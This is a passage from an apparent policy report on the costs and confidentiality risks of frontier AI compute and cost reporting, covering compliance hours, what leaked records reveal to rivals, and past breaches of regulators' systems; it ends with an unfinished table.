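Three estimates from other fields put the yearly cost at roughly a fifth of the initial cost. The California economists quoted by Rinehart expected later privacy assessments to cost 15 to 30 per cent of the first year's. The German figures imply about 17 per cent. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper proposing a common AI risk framework for Canada, found that organisations spent 192 to 256 hours on the first assessment of an AI system and 40 to 60 hours a year on maintenance. The yearly share could be higher for a frontier developer, because it often trains new models and each needs new figures.

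None of these estimates is for the itemised record that Casper and colleagues propose. As a rough guide, if each of the sixty answers in a ten-activity record took a software developer a full working day, the record would take 480 hours and cost about $44,000 at the California wage. The day per answer is an assumption, and the total leaves out legal review and the cost of the recording system. The total would rise quickly if an AI developer had to itemise hundreds of small experiments.

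Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish estimation methods, acceptable error margins and report templates, which would save each company from inventing its own.

### Costs beyond the paperwork

Delay could cost far more than the filing. At $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 idle chips cost $1.92 million a day, almost twice the cost of 10,000 hours of lawyers' time in a year. The Commerce proposal had no approval step, and neither does the European notification, so a developer can keep training while officials read what it sent. In New York, however, a large developer that forgot to renew its disclosure statement might have to stop work on frontier models as well as pay the daily fine.

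Possible penalties also make companies check their filings more carefully. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. At $100.61 an hour, $1 million pays for more than 9,900 hours of a lawyer's time, so a cautious company may spend longer reviewing a filing than writing it. Compute figures are especially hard to review because they are based on estimates. The Commission's 30 per cent margin of error makes this easier, since a developer that used a sound method does not have to justify an exact figure.

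A company that operates in several jurisdictions also has to report similar information more than once. For one model, it may have to give the European Commission a compute figure and file ownership statements with New York and Illinois, each with a different renewal date. If the model causes a serious safety incident, the company has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California.

*SCITUS* provides some evidence of how much work duplication adds. It covers 15 Canadian organisations, which dealt with an average of four jurisdictions each. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the content in their separate sets of documents overlapped. They still missed an average of 15 per cent of the requirements. Ten of the 15 were public bodies and none is identified as a frontier developer, so the hours may not apply to companies such as OpenAI. The overlap is more informative because it suggests that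 much of the extra work is rearranging the same material.

Companies can reuse some of that material across the state laws. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* advises companies to check whether their existing frameworks and documents will work for both. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A compute total would be harder to reuse if more governments asked for one, because the counting rules differ.

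Finally, a company may change its training plans to stay below a threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs give companies a reason to restructure projects to obey the letter of the European law but escape its requirements. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses one way to do this, which is to extensively fine-tune a model trained below the threshold.

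Reporting alone is a weak reason to keep a training run below the threshold. A developer would have to cut almost a fifth of the 40,000-chip run, worth about $32 million, to get it under 10^26 operations and avoid paperwork that probably costs less than $1 million. A developer whose planned run was only 2 per cent over the threshold could trim it much more cheaply, but would more likely do so to avoid the safety frameworks, audits and penalties that apply at the same threshold.

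### Small firms and open-source projects

SIIA warned that quarterly reports would burden start-ups. The Bureau had certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities, because it expected the rule to cover only well-resourced technology companies. For this purpose, a small business had at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. But a start-up with no sales and a lot of investors' money could count as small and still train a model above 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* puts the cost of such a run at about $100 million, so a start-up that could pay for one could also pay for the reports.

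Counts of large models support the Bureau. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and its best estimates put only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26. Twelve companies made the 33 models, and most of these companies are very large, such as Google, Meta, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Others, such as Mistral and Inflection, are younger and smaller, but a company that can pay for a 10^25-operation training run is not small by ordinary standards. The list ends with models from mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached 10^25 operations, so the true number is higher now.

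More companies will cross the thresholds if governments leave them unchanged. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (about 10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. These forecasts are for models, not companies, and one company may train many of the models. But as computation gets cheaper, less wealthy developers will be able to reach a fixed threshold, and the same paperwork will take up a larger share of their budgets.

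New York and Illinois mostly avoid this problem by requiring ownership statements only from companies that also meet their revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The EU requires notification regardless of revenue, so a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP has to file, but the filing is short.

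The objection about open-source projects is more about who is responsible for reporting than how many hours it takes. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* pointed out that the Bureau wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights. A project with many informal contributors in several countries may have no clear answer and nobody assigned to file. The Center feared that this would discourage people from contributing, but it did not estimate the cost.

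No project of that kind appears on Epoch AI's list. The open models on it, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, came from companies that clearly owned them and had lawyers to handle the reporting. The Center's concern would matter in practice if volunteers pooled enough chips to pass a threshold, or if a government set one low enough to reach them. The planned survey of biological models could have reached them, since a university laboratory can afford a run of 10^23 operations.

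### The regulator's own costs

Officials also have to read what they receive. CCIA warned that quarterly filing would force the Bureau to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA thought the volume could make the information less useful. Both had an interest in shorter forms, but the Bureau gave no estimate of its own staff time that could be used to check their warnings.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. This estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which would have required the department to receive incident reports and audit summaries, investigate violations and publish an annual report. The final law sends incident reports to a different office, so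 the actual costs will differ.

At the lawyers' wage, all 5,000 hours of the companies' work under the Commerce proposal would have cost about $503,000 a year, a quarter of what California's Department of Justice expected to spend. The two sets of duties differ, and most of California's money was for enforcement and other work besides reading reports. But a government that collects records and intends to act on them may well spend more than the companies spend filing them.

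A dedicated regulator would cost much more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed commission for frontier AI companies to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover this, so companies would pay for much of the oversight as well as for their own paperwork. New York now has an office that runs the registration portal for its law and a separate enforcement unit, which the Attorney General announced on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

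Officials will have more to read as the number of models grows. If they received one itemised record for each model above 10^26 operations, they would have about 30 records by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, based on Epoch AI's central projection. With ten activities in each record, the number of entries to check would rise from about 300 to more than 2,000 over that period.

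## What the records would reveal to a rival or a foreign state

Someone who obtained a developer's compute and cost records would learn how the developer builds its models, but would not have the weights that make up a model. The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model fill two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while a compute record fills a few pages. To reproduce the model, a thief would still need the training data, the software, people who could use them and the computation, which costs about $173 million for the 40,000-chip run.

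The harm from a leak depends on which items were in the file. Nobody appears to have measured this, so the table ranks the items by judgement, with the most sensitive first.

| Item | What a rival or foreign state would learn | How much is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of security measures | How the developer protects its weights, and where the gaps are | General policies, but few details |
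| Planned runs | How large the next model will be, and when to expect it | Very little |
| Breakdown by activity | Which kinds of work the developer pays for, and which it abandoned | Very little |
| Cluster locations | Which buildings to watch or attack | Many of the sites, but not always who uses them |
| Total compute or cost | The scale of a model or project | Company-wide costs, and rough estimates for models |
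| Date of a completed run | When training ended | Roughly, from the release date |
| Notice | That a model is above the threshold | Usually obvious for the largest companies |

Security descriptions come first because they could help someone steal the weights. An account of where a company keeps its weights, who can open them and which protections it has yet to install would be much more useful to an intelligence service than the name of the security standard the company follows, which reveals little. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered security measures, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments keep a register of models that would include a description of the standards protecting them. A regulator that wants only compute or cost figures does not need to hold such a description.

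Records of a planned training run are more sensitive than records of a finished one because a rival still has time to respond, for example by bringing forward its own release. The European Commission can receive a compute figure before training starts, so even a single total can reveal a developer's plans. That figure becomes much less sensitive once the model is on sale.

### From a compute total to a model's size

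A rival that learns only that a model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train cannot work out the model's size or the amount of training data. The formula for training operations is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the total gives only the product of P and D, which is 2 × 10^25. The model could have half a trillion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, or two trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

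A rule of thumb narrows this down. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers get the best model from a fixed amount of compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. If D = 20 × P, then:

- 20 × P² = 2 × 10^25
- P² = 10^24, so P is one trillion parameters
- D is 20 trillion tokens

This guess is almost exactly right for the earlier one-trillion-parameter example, but only because that hypothetical model happens to follow the rule. It is less accurate for two real models whose details are public.

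| Model | Training compute | Guess from the rule | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 563 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 166 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active; 14.8 trillion tokens |

The guess for Llama is about 40 per cent too large. Meta trained it on almost 39 tokens per parameter, probably because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The guess for DeepSeek-V3 is much worse, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts (or sparse) model and only its active parameters add to the compute. The guess is about a quarter of the model's total parameters and more than four times its active parameters.

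The 20-token rule also fails when a developer spends most of its compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. The rule does not cover this stage, whose compute depends on how many answers the model attempts. If nine-tenths of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning, pre-training would have used only 1.2 × 10^25. Applying the rule to pre-training alone would give about 316 billion parameters, but a rival that applied it to the total would estimate about three times as many.

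### What a breakdown adds

An itemised record would spare a rival much of the guesswork. If pre-training and reinforcement learning had separate entries, the rival could apply the formula only to the stage where it works. The template from Casper and colleagues also requires the developer to show its calculation. If the developer calculates compute from the model, it must show the number of parameters and tokens, so a rival would not have to estimate them. A calculation from the hardware shows chips, hours and utilisation instead, which do not give the model's size.

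The same problem arises on a smaller scale in Europe, where the developer must describe how it arrived at its single figure. A developer worried about leaks can reduce the risk by choosing the hardware method.

A model's size is commercially useful information because it largely determines what the model costs to run. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. At $2 per chip-hour and an assumed 20 per cent utilisation, generating a million tokens would cost very roughly $5.60 with a dense one-trillion-parameter model and 20 cents with a model that has 37 billion active parameters. A rival that knew the size could estimate the developer's profit on each sale and decide how far to undercut its price.

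### What cost adds

A cost figure tells a rival more when it also has the compute figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Someone who knows the cost, the number of operations and the type of chip can calculate the hourly price per chip divided by the utilisation. For the 40,000-chip run this is about $5, which could mean a price of $2 at 40 per cent utilisation or $1.50 at 30 per cent. A rival that knows the market price can then estimate how efficiently the developer runs its chips. If it already has a good idea of the utilisation, it can instead estimate the developer's discount.

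Cost can also hint at the kind of training. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training on the chips that Chinese companies use. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training at 40 per cent utilisation and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning at 10 per cent. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training costs about $112 million and reinforcement learning about $225 million, which is two-thirds of the total cost for a third of the operations.

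A rival could work out from the two totals alone that average utilisation was about 20 per cent, but not whether it was low because the developer did a lot of reinforcement learning or because it ran its chips badly. With a record that itemised both compute and cost, the rival could tell which, and could also see how much the developer spends on pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

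The most valuable entries may be for work that never reached a released model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, they put the share at 22.6 per cent (MiniMax) and 12.3 per cent (Z.ai). The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They point out that a competitor who learned what works could skip much of this research and reach the same result at a much lower cost.

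If a leaked compute breakdown showed which experiments a developer had abandoned, it would help rivals with few chips the most. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million over a comparable year. A company with MiniMax's budget cannot repeat OpenAI's experiments, so a list of the abandoned ones could save it from expensive mistakes. A foreign government trying to help its own developers catch up would want the same list.

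However, the evidence that followers save money this way is weak. If they did, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax does, but its share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. A rival who read a line such as "synthetic data, 3 × 10^24 operations, discarded" would learn where the developer had looked but not what it tried or why it failed. The template's descriptions of each activity could reveal more than its numbers.

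### The developers' case for secrecy

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method from the technical report. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

Anthropic made the competitive argument more specifically in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. It rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies". The warning supports the case for secrecy, but it also means that some of Anthropic's largest rivals can already see much of its compute use. Google would therefore learn less from a leak at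 a regulator than OpenAI or a Chinese developer would.

The safety argument is stronger for training methods than for totals. McKernon and colleagues warn that someone could use leaked techniques to build a powerful model without knowing how to do so safely, and that sharing data could encourage developers to race each other. They list model design, training algorithms and sources of training data as examples of commercially sensitive information, but not compute, which they want every developer to report to a confidential register.

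Disclosure in 2026 is uneven. DeepSeek has published its chip-hours and the size of its training dataset, and MiniMax and Z.ai release most of their models, which lets outsiders count the parameters. OpenAI has disclosed the total electrical power of the computing it uses and, in November 2026, a record of how well its base models predict text. The reported figures from Anthropic's prospectus cover the whole company. Company-wide figures like these do not show how much compute went into a particular model, and Denain and Wu wrote in March that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute.

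### What outsiders can estimate for a single model

Outsiders try to estimate training compute that developers don't disclose. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the research group calculates it from a model's hardware or design and, where neither is public, from its benchmark scores. Anyone with access to a model can use the last method by comparing its scores with those of models whose compute is known.

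Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence levels, each with a range that it expects to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The last column shows the range for an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26.

| Confidence level | Margin of error | Range for an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | 4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^27 |
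| Speculative | A factor of 31 | 3.9 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^27 |

Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the "speculative" group because it rests on secondhand reports. OpenAI's decision to withhold the figure therefore kept outsiders uncertain. A European notification, with its 30 per cent margin, would be far more precise.

A rival who used the figure to guess the model's size would lose much of that precision. Under the 20-token rule, size depends on the square root of compute, so a 31-fold error in compute becomes a roughly 5.6-fold error in size. But DeepSeek-V3's exact compute still gives a size estimate that is off by a factor of four. For sparse models, a leaked total might improve only slightly on an outsider's guess.

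### Satellite images and permits

Large data centres are hard to hide, so listing cluster locations in a government file is probably less dangerous than it seems. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find them in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that to work out the power of the computers inside. They then estimate the number of chips from the power and the likely type of chip.

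Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a public permit. Epoch AI believes its power estimates across all sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. In December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent.

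The result is a public page for each site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's total power as 237 megawatts, its cost as $9 billion and its capacity as the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips. It also lists the probable chip types and projects the site's size in 2028. The method works abroad too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Companies can also buy this kind of intelligence from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its own satellite-based model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

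Satellite images do not show what the chips are being used for. If the whole Omaha site trained a single model for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation in a 16-bit format, it could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, but the chips may instead be used to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the site, and says that arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret. A foreign state might therefore learn something new from a government record that linked a particular developer, or a particular model's weights, to a building.

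### What securities filings disclose

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose far more about their costs than any AI law requires. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. It shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Forlini reports that the company has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, and that the filing names its main suppliers and the chips it uses.

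Outsiders had already come close to estimating Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute. Using press reports, Epoch AI put it at $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, reports that the prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's estimate was about 7 per cent lower, and some of the difference may come from definitions.

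Suppliers' filings can also reveal what a developer spends on compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that SpaceX's prospectus records Anthropic paying it $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters.

OpenAI's costs have also become public without a prospectus. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites the Financial Times for the company's total spending in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chips at the end of that year in two ways. The company's disclosed power of 1.9 gigawatts implies the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, while its reported cloud spending implies 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 differed by about 30 per cent, so the close match for 2025 was partly luck. Rivals make such estimates too. In a memo that later leaked, OpenAI told its investors that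 Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Company-wide costs give only a loose idea of how much compute each model used. If research took two-thirds of Anthropic's first-half spending, it cost about $6 billion. If final training runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of that, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they cost roughly $570 million to $1.35 billion. At H100 prices and 40 per cent utilisation, that would pay for between 4 × 10^26 and 1 × 10^27 operations, spread over an unknown number of models. Anthropic also uses several other kinds of chip and may divide its spending differently from those three companies. The estimate is good enough to make a notice about crossing 10^26 operations redundant, but it cannot replace an itemised record.

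### How much secrecy is left, and for how long

For the largest developers, a leaked cost total would reveal little. A compute total would reveal more, since public estimates for some models are very rough, but a rival could do little with it. Most of the remaining secrets are in the breakdown by activity, the plans and the security details. A private company that publishes nothing has more to lose from a leak of any of these records than one preparing to sell shares.

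A compute total also becomes outdated quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a run that matched the world's largest would be a quarter the size of the largest one year later and a sixteenth after two years. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months, and reported in September that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A compute total also becomes less distinctive as more models pass 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI projects.

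Sometimes a company publishes its cost figures itself. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported on a leaked copy on 29 September. The leak exposed the cost figures less than four weeks before the company published the prospectus.

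Some records stay sensitive longer than others. A plan for a model is sensitive until the model is released, which may be only a few months. A list of failed experiments is useful to rivals for as long as they might try the same ideas. The location of a data centre can stay sensitive for decades, because the site does not move. A description of its security remains dangerous until the developer changes the protections described.

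## How records leak from government

A filing can leak while the developer is sending it, while the regulator stores it, or after the regulator passes it to another agency or a contractor. The risk grows the longer officials keep it. No public report appears to describe the theft of an AI developer's compute or cost records from a government, though governments have so far held few of them. Since 2016, intruders have taken companies' confidential information from at least three regulators in other industries: the US securities regulator, the US regulator of national banks and the European Medicines Agency.

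### Filing by e-mail

In its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive". It planned to have companies e-mail their quarterly notices, including their plans for large training runs. The Bureau had not decided how companies would send their answers to its much longer questionnaire, and it asked for advice on collecting and storing the data.

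The software trade group SIIA objected to e-mail, particularly the practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate message, because an intruder who can read the mailbox gets both. It asked the Bureau to keep the records in an isolated system, restrict who could open them and make them hard to copy out. It named a possible model, the portal that software suppliers use to send security declarations to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* asked for stronger safeguards than e-mail, a published description of the Bureau's security measures, and data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what is needed for a stated purpose.

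The objections were well founded, because hackers had read Commerce Department e-mail the year before. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that a group linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations in May and June 2023. The group opened the official and personal mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and also broke into the e-mail of the US ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

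The group needed no passwords because it had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to create the digital tokens that prove a user's identity to its e-mail service. Microsoft issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open almost any mailbox on the hosted service that many companies and governments use. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

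The State Department discovered the theft through an alert that its own staff had written, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department found out a week later, when Microsoft told it. The group could have read companies' secrets in the Commerce e-mails, but the Board did not describe what those e-mails contained, so the case does not establish that the group did.

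### The breach at the bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 US banks, which send it confidential information about their finances and security. An unidentified intruder read the OCC's e-mail for about 21 months. Banking Dive reports access to more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 e-mails from May 2023 to February 2025, while Claims Journal (2025) dates the start to June 2023. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors.

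The intruder used a service account, a type of account normally used by software rather than a person, with administrator privileges. Microsoft noticed unusual activity on the account and warned the OCC on 11 February 2025. Two weeks later, the OCC announced that the incident affected a "limited number" of accounts. By 8 April, the OCC (2025) had classified it as a major incident and told Congress that the e-mails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". On 14 April, the OCC (2025) confirmed in a letter to bank chief executives that the intruder had accessed information that banks had supplied for supervision.

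After the breach, JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending information to the OCC electronically, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Banking Dive reports that Bank of America did the same. Citi continued, partly because it had not been sending classified information by e-mail. According to Robertson and colleagues' sources, banks routinely sent reports on their cybersecurity and assessments of their weak points to the OCC, which could help an attacker break into the banks. Some banks learnt from the press how serious the breach was.

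OCC examiners working inside the banks could still see the records. Otherwise, banks could share them on paper or flash drives, though advisers told S&P Global Market Intelligence that these were less efficient. None of these accounts describes a bank losing money from the theft, though the agency was still working through the stolen e-mails in April 2025. The clearest harm was to the regulator, which lost some access to information and some of the banks' trust. An AI regulator could expect a similar reaction, especially if it relied on developers to volunteer more than the law required.

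An agency can do well in a security audit and still suffer such a breach. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) records that the agency achieved Level 4 maturity, one below the top level, in its federal security audit for fiscal year 2025, the same year Microsoft found the intruder.

### Breaches of filing systems

Dedicated filing systems avoid some of the weaknesses of e-mail, but intruders have broken into them too. Public companies file their results through EDGAR, a system run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC (2019) accused a Ukrainian hacker of breaking into EDGAR in 2016 and passing unpublished results to traders. The traders allegedly traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October of that year and made at least $4.1 million.

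The stolen documents were test files, which companies can upload to check that EDGAR will accept the real filing. Some companies had put their actual results in them, although they did not have to. Any developer that tested a new reporting portal with its real compute figures would take the same risk.

*Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, describes a test file that one company uploaded at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016. Six minutes later, hackers copied it to a server in Lithuania. By 3:59 p.m. a trader had bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares, and at 4:02 p.m. the company announced its results. The trader made more than $270,000 by selling the shares over the next day. These are allegations in an indictment, but they show that information can be worth stealing even when it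 will be public within half an hour, and a notice of a planned training run stays sensitive for months.

In January 2024 an intruder attacked the tool US chemical plants used to report to CISA. The agency's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that the intruder took control of a remote-access device connected to the tool and returned to the device several times over two days. The tool held lists of dangerous chemicals, assessments of each site's weaknesses and plans for its alarms, barriers and cybersecurity. These plans resemble the descriptions of security measures that the Commerce Department wanted from AI developers.

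CISA found no evidence that the intruder got past the device or took any data. It had encrypted everything in the tool and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. It still notified the plants, because it could not rule out that the intruder had seen their records. Eight months later, SIIA suggested CISA's portal for software suppliers as a model. That portal was separate from the chemical tool, which encryption seems to have protected.

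### Stolen files that the thieves altered

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about COVID-19 vaccines it was assessing. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents from their submissions. In January 2021 the EMA confirmed that some third-party documents had appeared online.

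Within three days, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) added that the thieves had changed some of its internal e-mails before publishing them, and warned that the changes could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole an AI developer's compute record could alter it in the same way, for example by moving a total from just below a threshold to just above it. The developer could then prove the document false only by releasing the real figure.

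### Other agencies and contractors

Each time officials share a record, they create another copy that someone can steal. The Bureau of Industry and Security conducts industrial surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies. It planned to collect the AI reports under the same survey programme, so some of those agencies would probably have received the answers. Federal law restricts disclosure of the survey answers, but hackers could still steal them from the least secure system that holds a copy.

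Contractors often run those systems. A contractor managed the OCC's e-mail, and after the breach the agency said it had tightened its oversight of that work. It also used a contractor to help review the stolen messages, so still more people read what the banks had sent. Robertson and colleagues describe another breach, which the Treasury revealed in December 2024. Hackers backed by the Chinese government entered its network through an outside provider and reached some unclassified documents and the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary.

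The European Commission lost data through its suppliers in March 2026. According to BeyondMachines (2026), which summarises an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity service, attackers had tampered with Trivy, a widely used program that checks software for security flaws. On 19 March they used it to steal a key to the Commission's accounts with Amazon's cloud service. The Commission's security staff noticed suspicious activity five days later. By then the attackers had copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, e-mail addresses and the content of some e-mails.

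The European Commission said that data had been taken from its Europa websites, according to Engadget's *European Commission confirms data breach*. SecurityWeek reports that the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have more than 350 gigabytes of data, including contracts and confidential documents. But Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reports that a spokesman said the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems. The attackers' claim to have confidential documents is therefore unconfirmed.

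### Insiders and mistakes

A record can also leak without a hacker. The OCC trains its staff to avoid releasing sensitive information without permission, infecting a device with malicious software, losing equipment or an identity card, sending personal data in unencrypted email, and falling for a fraudulent message. Any of these could expose a developer's filing.

A company commenting on the Commerce proposal could have disclosed confidential information by misnaming a file. The Bureau told companies to begin the names of confidential files with "BC" and public files with "P", and said it would treat files with any other name as public and post them online. It also advised companies to scan a paper copy of the public version, because readers can sometimes recover text blacked out electronically. These instructions covered comments on the rule, not the AI reports themselves, but officials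 who release part of a report face the same problem with redaction.

A disloyal official is harder to guard against, because the official may need to open the file for work. Logging who copies what can help protect an itemised record of several pages, but it does little for a compute total such as "1.2 × 10^26", which anyone who reads it can remember. As far as is publicly known, none of the breaches described here began with a disloyal employee. That does not show that such leaks are rare, because an official who repeats a number in conversation leaves no trace in a computer log.

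### The European Commission and AI-assisted attacks

Security at the Commission matters more than at most government bodies because the Commission collects compute totals. It has had at least three incidents in 2026. SecurityWeek mentions an intrusion reported in February, before the theft from the Amazon accounts in March. The Commission detected another attack on 22 October.

The cyberattack on the European Commission disrupted several internal applications for about ten days. A spokesman confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), and an EU official identified one of the tools as ARTEX, which is publicly available. As of 19 November, the Commission had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission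 cyberattack* (2026) described the attack as still under way on 23 November. On 24 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, a Commission website, and that the Commission had suspended access to it.

None of these reports mentions notifications under the AI Act, but it is too early to conclude that the notifications are safe, because first accounts of a breach often understate the damage. The OCC's "limited number" of accounts grew to more than 100, and the Commission found the exposed names a month after detecting the attack.

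AI probably makes government records easier to steal. In its 2026 report, the OCC warned that AI lowers the barrier for attackers and increases the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks on financial institutions. It listed automated searches for targets, faster discovery of software flaws and more convincing fraudulent messages. It did not measure how much successful attacks had increased. Regulators also use AI to find flaws and spot intruders, so the net effect is uncertain. Still, a regulator that bases its plans on breaches from 2016 to 2024 may underestimate the risk.

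### Which breaches exposed companies' secrets

| Breach | What the intruders reached | Did they obtain companies' secrets? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
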